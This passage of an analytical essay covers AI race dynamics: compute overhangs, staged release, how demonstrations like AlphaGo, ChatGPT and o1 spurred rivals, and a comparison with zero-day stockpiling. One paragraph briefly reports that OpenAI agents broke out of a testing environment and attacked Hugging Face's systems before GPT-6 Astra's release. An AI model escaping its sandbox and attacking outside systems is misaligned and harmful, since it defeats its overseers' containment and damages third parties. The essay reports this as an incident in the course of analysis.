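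Christiano also described how early spending can slow later growth. If AI companies buy all the available chips today, they can train bigger models next year, but the next increase must wait for manufacturers to produce more chips, and the one after that must wait for new factories. He would rather a transformative system cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because that would leave less room to scale up quickly.

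The case for speed depends on how much time it returns later. Suppose that bringing progress forward by one day now slows it by $c$ days later, and that a later day is worth $v$ times as much for safety as a day now. Speeding up is then worthwhile if

$$cv > 1$$

Christiano guessed that $c$ was about 0.5 for improvements to language-model agents, which carry out long tasks in many small steps, though he was sympathetic to values from 0 to 0.9. He put $v$ at about 2 for technical safety research, because researchers would have more powerful systems to study. The product of these estimates is 1, so speeding up would neither help nor harm. He expected later days to be worth even more for policy, but remained unsure whether faster progress on agents was good overall.

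These numbers don't support speeding up AI in general. Christiano notes that $c$ must average zero across all kinds of progress, because speeding everything up by a day brings powerful AI a day closer. The argument can justify early investment only in areas that would otherwise be neglected and then grow rapidly. He placed software above the average and improvements in the quantity and quality of compute well below it.

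The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes the related argument that policies meant to keep dangerous AI out of most people's hands make shocks "much more sudden when they do occur".

### Evidence from other technologies

In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, 2023), Jeffrey Heninger tested whether progress catches up after a pause. He searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases in which something external stopped a technology while its main input kept improving, and rapid growth then returned the technology to its old trend. He found no good example.

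The closest case was the land speed record, which didn't change from 1939 to 1947 and didn't improve significantly until 1963. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft during the Second World War, but private buyers couldn't easily get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and the record rose very rapidly for two years. It didn't quite reach its earlier trend, and progress soon stopped again. Few people had spent much money on fast cars, so engineers might have adopted jet engines sooner for a more valuable technology.

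Optical cables fit the expected curve better, with a pause followed by rapid growth back to the old trend. But the pause had a technical cause, because engineers had to make three changes at once to get the next generation working. A reader suggested aircraft carriers, which the United States built in large numbers during the Second World War after years of treaty limits. Heninger found the data on the size of navies too unreliable to settle the question, and he thought that navies grow mainly in response to the international situation.

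Heninger suggests several reasons why catch-up growth is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, and investors and skilled workers leave a field when they expect it to stagnate. A pause can also slow the inputs themselves, since AI companies are among the main buyers of the chips they use. If available computing power grows by a factor of $h$ each year, a pause of $T$ years leaves an overhang of at most

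$$h^{T}$$

If computing power tripled each year, there would be nine times as much at the end of a two-year pause as at the start. If weaker demand cut growth to 1.5-fold a year, there would be only 2.25 times as much.

Heninger's evidence weakens the case against slowing AI development, but it doesn't show that secret development is harmless. A company that continues its research in private still buys chips, hires people and raises money, so the forces that slow growth after a ban don't affect it. It can also reveal a finished system immediately, while an industry coming out of a pause has to build one first.

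### Altman's chips and Alexander's criticism

OpenAI's plans made its overhang argument less convincing. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, was seeking up to $7 trillion to expand chip production. Obsolete calculated that even 1% of that would nearly double the previous year's spending on chip-making equipment, and argued that the plan contradicted Altman's earlier warning about compute. A larger chip supply would also weaken the limit Christiano described, where companies run out of chips and must wait for new factories. OpenAI could answer that chips in constant use aren't an overhang, but once AGI exists, a company could move those chips from other work to scaling it up.

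The blogger Scott Alexander (2023) argued in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* that if OpenAI wanted society to adapt gradually, it would release one system, then wait until people had adjusted and researchers had learned what they could before releasing another. Instead, it launched ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. Alexander concluded that OpenAI was gradual only in the sense that it wasn't doing lots of research in secret and releasing it all at once.

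Only that limited sense matters for premise 4, which is about how progress is divided into steps, whereas Alexander's complaint is about how much time people have between steps. If a company releases models twice as often because it is improving them twice as fast, the steps stay the same size but society has half as long to respond to each one.

Alexander hadn't asked OpenAI for its reasons, but he had heard enough debates to guess at some arguments for moving quickly. One is that a responsible company should keep its lead until AI becomes dangerous, then use that lead to work on safety, when the systems available to study will be more informative. Another is that a minor but frightening accident might prompt governments to act, and going faster now could leave more time between that accident and the real danger.

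The remaining defence of step-by-step release is another overhang argument. If researchers find the easy algorithmic improvements now, further progress will depend on compute, which grows slowly and is hard to hide. If they leave those improvements undiscovered, a system slightly smarter than people might find them and quickly become far more capable. Secrecy undermines this defence. When a company keeps an improvement private, its own systems have one fewer to discover, but other developers' systems can still discover it and improve suddenly.

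Alexander doubted all three. OpenAI's rivals had caught up within months, so there was little sign that it had a lead to use. Safety researchers told him they already had all the work they could handle with existing models. And each defence relies on companies or governments behaving well later, when the commercial pressure may be stronger.

### When employees are the first users

By 2026 OpenAI was using its own AI heavily before releasing it to the public. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every workday by a person. OpenAI can therefore learn a great deal from internal use without releasing anything. But its researchers are a narrow sample of a model's eventual users, and their experience doesn't help anyone outside the company adapt.

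An AI system can still affect people outside the company that built it before it is released. Weeks before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a group of its agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outsiders learned about AI's abilities through an accident involving a system they hadn't chosen to use.

Astra also shows how little time there may be to learn from one model before building the next. OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September, six days after starting to train the stronger model behind the October mathematics results. It released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later. The stages of GPT-2's release in 2019 were only slightly further apart, at about three months, but OpenAI had already finished the largest version and given it to outside researchers to study. Astra was not a small step either, as Axios' *Labs are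 begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported talk of a "generational leap".

OpenAI had anticipated in 2025 that it might need to limit some releases. It suggested releasing a model only to trusted users, or releasing technologies the AI had developed instead of the AI itself. The October manuscripts fit the second option, but publishing them could not give OpenAI the feedback that comes from wide use of a model.

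Three days after Astra's release, Pachocki wrote that he expected further capability jumps at least as large as those of the previous three years if development continued on its current path. This forecast is compatible with OpenAI's 2025 description of AGI as one point in a series, but if it is right, the small changes that Trager thought gradual release needs are unlikely. Pachocki doubted that any company had made its systems safe enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He promised that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

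If OpenAI trains a stronger model and keeps it private, the gap between the best internal and public models grows. If it doesn't train the model, there is no new capability to hide, although chips and untested methods may accumulate, which is the overhang OpenAI warned about in 2023. Pachocki's strongest argument for continuing to scale quickly is now that people will need powerful AI to defend themselves against other AI. Defenders would need access to such systems, so this is also a reason to release them, at least to the people who protect important infrastructure.

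The risk of a sudden catch-up depends on who slows down and for how long. If OpenAI stopped alone, its rivals would keep advancing the public frontier, and its return might surprise few people. If every leading company stopped, investors and chip makers would probably stay through a short pause, which would weaken Heninger's reasons for expecting little catch-up growth. But a short pause also leaves less to catch up on, because if available computing power triples each year, it grows only about 10% in a month.

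## How public demonstrations speed up competitors

Releasing systems step by step gives the public time to adjust, but it also shows competitors what each system can do. Even if a company keeps its methods secret, rivals learn a good deal from these demonstrations and may respond by working faster. Bostrom warned in 2017 that openness about capabilities might intensify the race between developers.

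### What a rival learns

Suppose that an organisation is deciding whether to try to build something. The attempt is worthwhile if

$$pV > K$$

where $p$ is the chance that it succeeds, $V$ is the value of success and $K$ is the cost. A demonstration can change all three. It proves that the goal is achievable, which raises $p$. It hints at the kind of system that works, so a rival can skip some dead ends and $K$ falls. If customers rush to use the product, rivals learn that $V$ is large.

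A company that sees a 10% chance of earning $5 billion from a $1 billion project should turn it down, because the expected return is only $0.5 billion. If a demonstration raises the chance to 50%, the expected return is $2.5 billion. Many organisations can't pay $K$ themselves, and someone else's success helps them persuade investors to fund the project. A demonstration can also discourage a rival if it suggests that the leader will take most of $V$.

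Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) catalogues ways that true information can do harm, and it names several of these effects. In an idea hazard, a general idea creates a risk even without detailed plans. Demonstrating that a nuclear bomb is possible, for example, makes it more likely that someone will build another. A template hazard arises when others can copy an example, such as the way a firm organises its work. An attention hazard arises when someone points out a promising idea that is already public, which saves rivals from searching through many possibilities. A demonstration that convinces investors fits best under this heading. Any of these can lead to a competitiveness hazard, the risk that a competitor becomes stronger by learning something. Bostrom doesn't estimate how common or serious these harms are.

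The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how Anthropic published test results for its Mythos model in a 244-page report on 7 April 2026 but considered the model too capable at hacking for general release. Anthropic didn't reveal its method, and most competitors couldn't try the model, but they all learned from the results that a model could reach that level.

### AlphaGo and China's AI plan

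AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 and Ke Jie, China's best Go player, in May 2017. On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan set a target for the core AI industry to produce 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) a year by then. It calls AI a new focus of international competition (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017).

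*Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) reports that two professors who advised on China's AI plan called AlphaGo's success a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. They said it prompted officials to reconsider the country's AI strategy immediately. The claim comes from a single New York Times article, and Quartz noted at the time that the article did not name the professors. Kai-Fu Lee's book *AI Superpowers* popularized the story and treats AlphaGo's match against Ke Jie as the trigger.

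The dates fit some versions of the story better than others.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | The State Council's "Internet Plus" guideline includes AI |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| May 2016 | Ministries issue a three-year AI plan |
| July 2016 | The government lists 15 scientific megaprojects, none of them for AI |
| September 2016 | Experts begin drafting an AI strategy that runs to 2030 |
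| February 2017 | The government adds AI as the sixteenth megaproject |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| July 2017 | The State Council publishes its AI plan |

The Ke Jie match came too late to have started work on the strategy. Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016) records that the experts met on 1 September 2016, almost nine months before the match. The Lee Sedol match could have prompted the strategy, since it took place less than six months before the experts met. That match could also explain why the government added AI to its megaprojects after first leaving it out.

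But Chinese officials had begun planning for AI before either match. The three-year plan, *“互联网+”人工智能三年行动实施方案*, carried out the 2015 guideline and aimed to create an AI market on the scale of 100 billion yuan by 2018. Officials issued it only two months after AlphaGo played Lee, so they had probably started work on it before the match. Ding calls it a myth that China's AI planning began with the State Council's plan, although he accepts AlphaGo as one turning point. He also found that Chinese officials used American AI strategy as a reference point, and the White House published an AI research strategy in October 2016.

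*China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) explains the plan largely through Chinese politics. Creemers places it in a long tradition of central planning and says it lacks the single clear goal of a moonshot. Triolo and his co-author Webster think the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing influence, pushed for the plan to keep itself relevant. They also expected private companies to make China a leader in some uses of AI with or without the plan. So even if AlphaGo caused the plan, it may not have sped up Chinese AI progress much.

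AlphaGo most plausibly raised the priority of work that was already under way. DeepMind had published its method in January 2016, so the matches taught Chinese researchers little about how to build such a system. But they did attract attention, and officials who would never have read a paper in *Nature* could follow the defeat of a Go champion. Bostrom's term "evocation hazard" also fits here, since it covers cases where a vivid presentation moves people in a way that dry prose does not.

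### ChatGPT and Google's "code red"

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. About three weeks later, SiliconANGLE (2022) relayed a New York Times report that Google saw it as a "code red" threat to its search engine. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, redirected the work of many groups. 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT* describes how the company moved staff onto AI prototypes and products. By January, Google planned to unveil more than 20 products in 2023 and had called in its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, according to a later Times report in the Deccan Herald. Bloomberg's sources, cited by The Decoder, said that every Google service with more than a billion users had to include generative AI within months.

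Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's release. Fortune (2023) reported that Bard ran on LaMDA, a language model that Google already had and that one of its engineers had described as sentient the year before. Google had also invented the transformer, so it already knew that a chatbot was possible and roughly how to build one. It learned from ChatGPT's release how many people wanted a chatbot, and that they might use one instead of Google's search engine. Google therefore had more to gain from releasing a successful chatbot and more to lose from doing nothing.

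Bard is therefore evidence that a demonstration can bring releases forward, which is different from speeding up research. Google narrowed the gap between the internal and public frontiers by releasing a model it had been holding back. Any effect on research came later, through funding and reorganisation. Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in January 2023, and Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April.

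Competition from Microsoft may also explain some of Google's hurry. Google announced Bard one day before Microsoft unveiled a chatbot for its rival search engine, Bing. But Google had declared its emergency in December, before Microsoft's new investment, and did so because of ChatGPT, according to reports from inside the company. The evidence for cause and effect is therefore much stronger here than in China.

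### Anthropic's unreleased chatbot

Anthropic could have released a chatbot before its competitors. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the company trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It also says Anthropic tries to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities "even without publication". In other words, Anthropic thought showing a capability could do harm even if it kept the method secret.

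Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* (2024) puts the end of Claude's training slightly later, in the summer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Perrigo that he had wanted to avoid triggering a race. He suspected he had been right, but said it was "not totally clear-cut". In February 2026, Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* quoted him as calling the decision "very commercially expensive".

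Even if an earlier release of Claude would have had the same effect as ChatGPT, Anthropic's delay postponed the race by at most six to nine months, and probably less, because Anthropic would have needed time to turn a trained model into a product. It released Claude in March 2023, when the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. This timing was consistent with its reasoning, since a demonstration helps rivals less when they have already seen something similar. But a year later Anthropic released Claude 3, which was by some measures the most capable public system.

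Keeping Claude private may have hastened ChatGPT's release. A Reuters investigation, published in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026), found that OpenAI had considered launching a chat-based assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, OpenAI heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Altman told staff to get one ready as quickly as possible, and the company released ChatGPT two weeks later. If Reuters' four sources are right, the rumours brought the launch forward by about three and a half months.

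### DeepSeek's R1 and the American response

When DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, American companies already knew from o1 that a model could learn to reason. They were surprised that a Chinese company with limited access to advanced chips had matched o1 within months and at apparently low cost. DeepSeek also published its method and weights, so R1 went well beyond a demonstration and lowered $K$ for everyone.

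On 27 January Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value. President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry, and Altman promised to bring some of OpenAI's releases forward. OpenAI released a cheaper reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January. In February it began showing users more of its models' reasoning, and in August it released its first downloadable language models since GPT-2. Several government bodies banned DeepSeek's app from official devices. In April the Trump administration required a licence for Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China.

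Much of this would probably have happened anyway. OpenAI had said in December that it planned to release o3-mini around the end of January. It announced Stargate, a planned $500 billion data-centre project, the day after R1 appeared, far too soon for R1 to have been the cause. The Biden administration had tightened chip exports a week before R1, and officials had already discussed restricting the H20. OpenAI's greater openness is easier to attribute to R1, because the company had been becoming less open for years and Altman said within days that it needed a different approach to open source.

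Attention also contributed a lot to the shock. In December, DeepSeek had published the low training cost of V3, the model it built R1 on, but investors hardly reacted for a month. When they did, many concluded that AI would need fewer chips, the opposite of what one would expect if the demonstration had simply encouraged them to spend more.

OpenAI's o1 is a better test of whether a demonstration alone can speed up a rival, because OpenAI showed the results and hid the training method. According to Daily Sabah, three people familiar with the matter said that Amodei moved Anthropic's researchers towards reasoning models in late 2024 after seeing OpenAI's early success. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025. The account fits nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic took up large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. Anthropic would probably have taken it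 up eventually, since parts of the technique were already public, but o1 seems to have shown that it was worth a large investment.

### Mathematics in late 2026

Anthropic's recent mathematical results may be another example. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof on 8 September 2026 and posted its 722 manuscripts on 6 October. Anthropic's models proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. On 2 December, eight weeks after OpenAI posted the manuscripts, Anthropic posted a five-page proof by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. OpenAI had not revealed its training method, but it had shown that a single agent could sometimes solve a research problem for a modest sum, and a rival with a strong model could easily have decided to try the same.

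OpenAI's October release came too late to have shaped Anthropic's models. Large training runs take months, and Anthropic's chart of its internal models includes unreleased ones from August and September. But a company can choose new problems or assign more computing power to them within days, so the release could have affected how Anthropic used models it already had.

Two companies improving at a similar pace would also produce such proofs within weeks of each other even with no influence between them. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the AI testing company Arena, told Reuters that whenever one company releases something, people expect the other to follow soon. Both release so often that almost any result from one will come shortly after something from the other.

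Anthropic's records could show whether OpenAI's demonstrations caused the later proofs. If they did, the computing power Anthropic devoted to open problems should have risen sharply soon after 8 September or 6 October, and more in mathematics than in fields where OpenAI had shown nothing new. Internal messages giving OpenAI's results as the reason for the increase would be stronger evidence. A project already under way at the same scale in August would count against this explanation.

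### Rumours and the missile gap

Hiding capabilities can also intensify a race. Rivals who can't see what a competitor has may act on rumours or assume the worst. Bostrom notes that someone who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may infer that the idea is valuable and invest more in it.

The American fear of a "missile gap" is the best-known example. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik. It kept secret how many missiles it was building, while its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were turning them out like sausages. American intelligence projected that the Soviet Union could have hundreds within a few years, and John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961, after the first successful spy satellites, analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and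 25 launchers. The true number was about four, and the United States had dozens.

American secrecy prolonged the mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. Photographs from U-2 spy planes had shown no sign of a large Soviet deployment, but President Eisenhower was unwilling to reassure the public by revealing the flights. Fear of a Soviet lead helped Kennedy justify a rapid expansion of American missile forces. Even after better information was available, the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, partly because the Air Force and many members of Congress wanted a large force regardless of what the Soviet Union had.

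The missile gap also involved public demonstration as well as secrecy. Americans had seen proof that the Soviet Union could build a long-range missile, but they had to guess how many it had. AI companies often disclose their progress in a similarly partial way, publishing an impressive result but not the failures or the cost. A rival or a government could overestimate a company on that basis.

CSET (2023), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that the risk of miscalculation grows as companies and governments compete over AI. It recommends costly signals, which are statements or actions that would hurt the sender if it went back on them. It also advises leaders to consider both whether to "conceal or reveal" a capability and how to reveal it. Anthropic's delay in 2022 was costly, but the company didn't explain it publicly until the following March. OpenAI evidently heard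 about the chatbot but not about any firm commitment to hold it back. An announcement might have reassured OpenAI, but it would also have confirmed that Anthropic had a chatbot worth competing with.

### Visible progress may arrive sooner

These cases put a further cost on premise 4, because if rivals speed up after each visible step, a dangerous capability may arrive sooner than it would have in secret. Suppose that it is $D$ years away and that demonstrations make progress towards it $s$ times as fast. It then arrives earlier by

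$$D\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)$$

years. If $D$ is 4 and $s$ is 1.25, that is about ten months. Nobody has measured $s$, and the cases suggest that it varies a great deal. OpenAI's o1 redirected research at a rival, whereas ChatGPT's first effect on Google was to bring out a model that already existed. If Kokotajlo is right that the leading companies are already racing about as hard as they can, $s$ is now close to 1 for them, though it could still be higher for governments or companies that have not yet committed much money.

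Public demonstrations can speed up competitors even when methods stay secret, so step-by-step release and published test results do not avoid the problem. Bostrom argues that if a country can keep its weapons secret for only about one generation, introducing new generations faster won't lengthen its lead and will only hurry both sides towards more destructive weapons. An AI company whose rivals catch up within months is in a similar position. Each stronger system it shows may win it customers for a while, but its rivals soon match that system, earlier than they otherwise would have.

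## Software vulnerabilities as an analogy: stockpile or disclose

An AI company usually can't tell whether a rival has already found its secret methods. Intelligence agencies that collect software flaws have the same problem, and researchers have measured how often two groups find the same flaw. Those measurements matter for premise 2, because a stock of secrets can grow large only if others are slow to rediscover them.

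### Zero-days and the decision to report them

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone manipulate a computer running it. It is a zero-day if the people who could fix it don't know about it and so have had zero days to respond. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability.

A researcher who wants a zero-day fixed usually tells the software's maker privately, and the details stay private until the maker has a correction (a patch) ready. This practice is called coordinated disclosure. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) reports that the process can take as little as a week for some open-source projects. However, users often wait months before installing a patch. Many makers pay for reports of flaws, but people who want to exploit a flaw almost always pay more.

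A government may want a software flaw both fixed and kept secret. Its spies can use the flaw to break into foreign computers, but its own citizens and hospitals often run the same software. In the United States, officials from several agencies weigh these interests through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), which dates from the Obama administration. The White House first published its charter on 15 November 2017, amid growing concern about stolen government hacking tools, according to The Washington Times (2017). Under the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), agencies should disclose a flaw unless they can demonstrate an overriding interest in using it.

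Whether to stockpile or disclose a software flaw depends partly on whether someone else will find it. Keeping the flaw secret does the public little harm if nobody else ever does. But if a hostile government already knows about it, each month of secrecy leaves the public exposed to an attack that a patch could prevent.

### Two measurements of rediscovery

The RAND Corporation report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied 207 exploits, dating from 2002 to 2016, from a private group that develops them for customers. Ablon and Bogart believed the collection was fairly similar to what a sophisticated government might hold. They found that the flaws behind about 40% of the exploits had become public.

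To estimate a yearly rate, they divided the period into years and removed the flaws that had become public by the end of each. In the median year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of the stock. The rate varied greatly from year to year. Over 90-day periods, the median was under 1%.

Ablon and Bogart also estimated how long an exploit lasts before its flaw becomes public. They used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients outlive a trial, because many flaws were still secret when the study ended. The average life was 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8. A quarter of the exploits lasted 18 months or less, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. No type of flaw lasted significantly longer than the others, although the sample may have been too small to detect a difference.

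Herr and colleagues used the makers' own records of serious flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone operating system Android, and OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic. They counted how many of these flaws at least two independent parties had reported. In the first version of their study, in July 2017, they covered more than 4,300 flaws and found that 15 to 20% were rediscovered within a year, according to Naked Security.

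They revised the study that October after learning that some of the apparent rediscoveries in Chrome were repeat reports from one person or from Google's automatic testing system. The corrected data cover 2,679 flaws, of which 12.7% had a second discoverer. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. OpenSSL's rate was only 3.5%, but that is based on two rediscoveries among 57 flaws, and the project's records are incomplete. For example, the records list only one of the two teams that found Heartbleed, OpenSSL's best-known flaw, within days of each other in 2014.

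### Why the estimates differ

The two studies looked at different kinds of flaws. RAND studied flaws found by specialists who wanted exploits that would work in real operations, and who may have searched by hand in places that others neglected. Herr and colleagues included any serious flaw reported to the software's maker, including those that automatic testing tools can find. More people are likely to find the same flaw when it is easy to find. The security company Bugcrowd told Herr and colleagues that second reports were less common for its most severe flaws (17%) than for the next level down (28%).

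The studies also defined rediscovery differently. RAND's study counted a privately held flaw as rediscovered only when an outsider made it public. Herr and colleagues counted a flaw as rediscovered when its maker received two reports of it, but they could rarely observe a second report after the patch came out, because there is little reason to report a fixed flaw. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries they observed came within a month of the first report. Their figure is therefore not a steady yearly rate, and an unreported flaw stays open to discovery for much longer than a reported one.

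Neither study could count people who find a flaw and keep it secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of stockpiling worry most about hostile governments secretly finding the same flaws, whereas RAND measured how often flaws become public. Ablon and Bogart thought the overlap between two secret stockpiles could be higher than their figure if governments search in similar ways, or lower if each stops searching a product once it has a few working exploits.

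Some practitioners doubted that exploits last as long as RAND found. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reports that Brown, from the exploit company Exodus, put the average life at about one year and the maximum at three. He had no published data to support this, but RAND's data came from a single group and are not public either.

### From a yearly rate to a stock of secrets

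If the chance that someone else finds a secret is $c$ each year, the chance that someone has found it after $t$ years is

$$P(t) = 1-(1-c)^t$$

and the average time before someone else finds it is

$$\frac{1}{-\ln(1-c)}$$

years. The table applies these formulas to RAND's rate, to the lower end of Herr and colleagues' original estimate, and to an AI method with an assumed rate of 50%.

| Yearly collision rate ($c$) | Found within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 6.9 years | Average time until found |
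|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 6% | 11% | 33% | 17 years |
| 15% | 15% | 28% | 67% | 6.2 years |
| 50% (assumed for an AI method) | 50% | 75% | 99% | 1.4 years |

RAND's two main results are inconsistent under this formula. A constant rate of 5.7% implies an average life of 17 years, not 6.9, and an average life of 6.9 years implies a rate of about 13.5%. One reason is that the life estimate uses only 127 of the 207 exploits, leaving out, for example, flaws that disappeared when programmers rewrote the code for other reasons. Another is that the rate varied widely from year to year, and 5.7% is the median. The 13.5% rate is close to Herr and colleagues' revised 12.7%, so the two studies' findings may be closer than their best-known figures.

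A constant rate is a simplification. People find the easy flaws first and leave the harder ones, so the rate for any particular collection should fall over time. It can also rise suddenly, because a published flaw leads researchers to look for others in the same part of the program.

The last column of the table also implies a limit on how large a stock of exclusive secrets can become. Suppose that a company makes discoveries at a steady pace and loses each one when a rival finds it. Its stock stops growing when it equals the number of discoveries the company makes in the average time before a rival finds a given one. At a rate of 5.7%, that is 17 years' worth of discoveries. At 50%, it is only 1.4 years' worth, though that would still reduce the compute needed about 13-fold if methods improve sixfold a year.

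The 50% rate is only an illustration. DeepSeek took about four months to match OpenAI's o1, which would suggest a much higher rate, but DeepSeek had already seen what o1 could do. A method that no product has revealed might stay secret longer, as differential cryptanalysis did for 16 years. A rival that finds an AI method will usually keep it secret too. Rediscovery therefore limits how far one company can get ahead of its rivals, but several companies could all hold the same large stock of secret methods.

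### EternalBlue and WannaCry

The best-known failure of stockpiling involved EternalBlue, a tool the NSA developed to exploit a flaw in Microsoft Windows and used for more than five years. The NSA kept the flaw secret, although some of its staff thought the tool was so powerful that the agency should tell Microsoft, according to SC Magazine's *Global outcry following NSA's handling of hacking tool which led to WannaCry*.

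A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers then obtained EternalBlue along with other NSA tools. Goodin describes what followed in *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*. When the NSA learned of the theft, it warned Microsoft, which issued a patch in March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue in April. In May, attackers used a modified version in WannaCry, a program that spread between computers, locked their files and demanded a ransom. It infected more than 300,000 computers worldwide. Many of their owners had not installed the patch, and the NSA had not made clear to the public how serious the flaw was.

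This is close to what premise 3 describes. A capability that one organisation had held for years became available to everyone within a day, and people used it to cause serious damage a month later. But it got out through theft rather than rediscovery. At RAND's rate of 5.7% a year, there was about a 25% chance that someone else would find and disclose the flaw within five years, and the formula doesn't account for theft.

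Theft can also release many secrets at once, whereas rediscovery usually releases them one at a time. Herr and colleagues note that of five serious flaws in the Shadow Brokers' leak, outsiders had previously found and patched only one. Five flaws are far too few to estimate the rediscovery rate, but they show that most of a stock can still be secret when a thief releases it. An AI company faces a similar risk if someone steals its research code, which may contain several years of unpublished methods.

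EternalBlue also shows why a low rediscovery rate isn't enough to decide whether to keep a flaw secret. Ablon and Bogart give two possible explanations for a low rate. Flaws may be so common that fixing one gives the public little protection, or so hard to find that an adversary probably won't find the same one. Either explanation supports stockpiling. But even a small chance of losing a secret can be too great a risk if the damage would be severe enough. In *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities*, Schneier argues that a review process that leaves something as dangerous as EternalBlue unpatched for years isn't serving national security very well.

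Earlier disclosure would have deprived the NSA of a valuable source of intelligence, but it would have given users several years to install the patch instead of two months. The warning, although late, still made the release less harmful, because Microsoft's patch protected the people who installed it.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Secret AI methods resemble zero-days in that their holders gain an advantage from secrecy, can't be sure that nobody else has the secret, and may lose the advantage suddenly. The two differ mainly in what happens after disclosure.

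| | Software flaw | Secret AI method |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds it | An intelligence agency, a criminal group or a company that sells exploits | An AI developer |
| What secrecy provides | Access to other people's computers | Better or cheaper models than rivals have |
| How others get it | Rediscovery, theft or publication | Rediscovery, theft, publication or staff who change employers |
| What a private report achieves | The maker can remove the flaw | Nobody can remove the method |
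| What publication achieves after a patch | The flaw no longer works on updated computers | Any developer with enough chips can use the method |

A software vendor can usually patch a flaw, and once every computer has the patch, neither spies nor criminals can exploit it. No patch can disable a published method for training stronger AI models, so anyone who saved a copy can use it indefinitely. The public may still be able to reduce the harm, for example by improving its defences against AI hacking.

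Coordinated disclosure also relies on being able to tell the defender first. For software, the defender is the program's maker, which is easy to identify and has the access needed to fix the flaw. For an AI method, the organisations best able to understand a private report are often rival developers, who could use it to build stronger models without necessarily protecting anyone.

Unlike an exploit, an AI method doesn't exist mainly to harm other people. An exploit is useful because someone's computer is insecure, while a better training method can also make medical research cheaper or improve a translation tool. The VEP's preference for disclosure makes sense when publication leads to a fix, but it doesn't directly apply to methods whose publication spreads both benefits and dangers.

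The analogy is therefore stronger for premise 2 than for premise 4. It helps explain how fast a stock of secrets can leak and why its owner may not notice, but it doesn't imply that publishing AI methods would make people safer.

### Mythos and early access for defenders

Software vulnerabilities and AI progress became directly linked in 2026, when AI models became good enough to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* notes that the company's Mythos Preview model could find and exploit vulnerabilities on its own. Instead of releasing it generally in April, Anthropic gave defenders early access so they could look for flaws in their own software before attackers had an equally capable model.

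This approach adapts coordinated disclosure to a capability that nobody can patch. Anthropic couldn't remove Mythos's skill at finding flaws without making the model less useful to defenders, but it could use that skill to find and fix the flaws an attacker would need. Anthropic also didn't have to reveal how it had trained the model.

OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability and that only trusted testers would initially have access to its most powerful cybersecurity capabilities. The rest of the model could go to the public sooner. Both companies publicly disclosed that a dangerous capability existed but limited access to it.

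Defenders' head start lasts only until attackers get a comparable model. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) quotes an August letter urging companies to use this "defenders' window" to fix weaknesses that had built up over years. Other abilities have reached downloadable models in roughly four to eight months. If hacking ability spreads as quickly, defenders have that long to find flaws, write patches and persuade people to install them.

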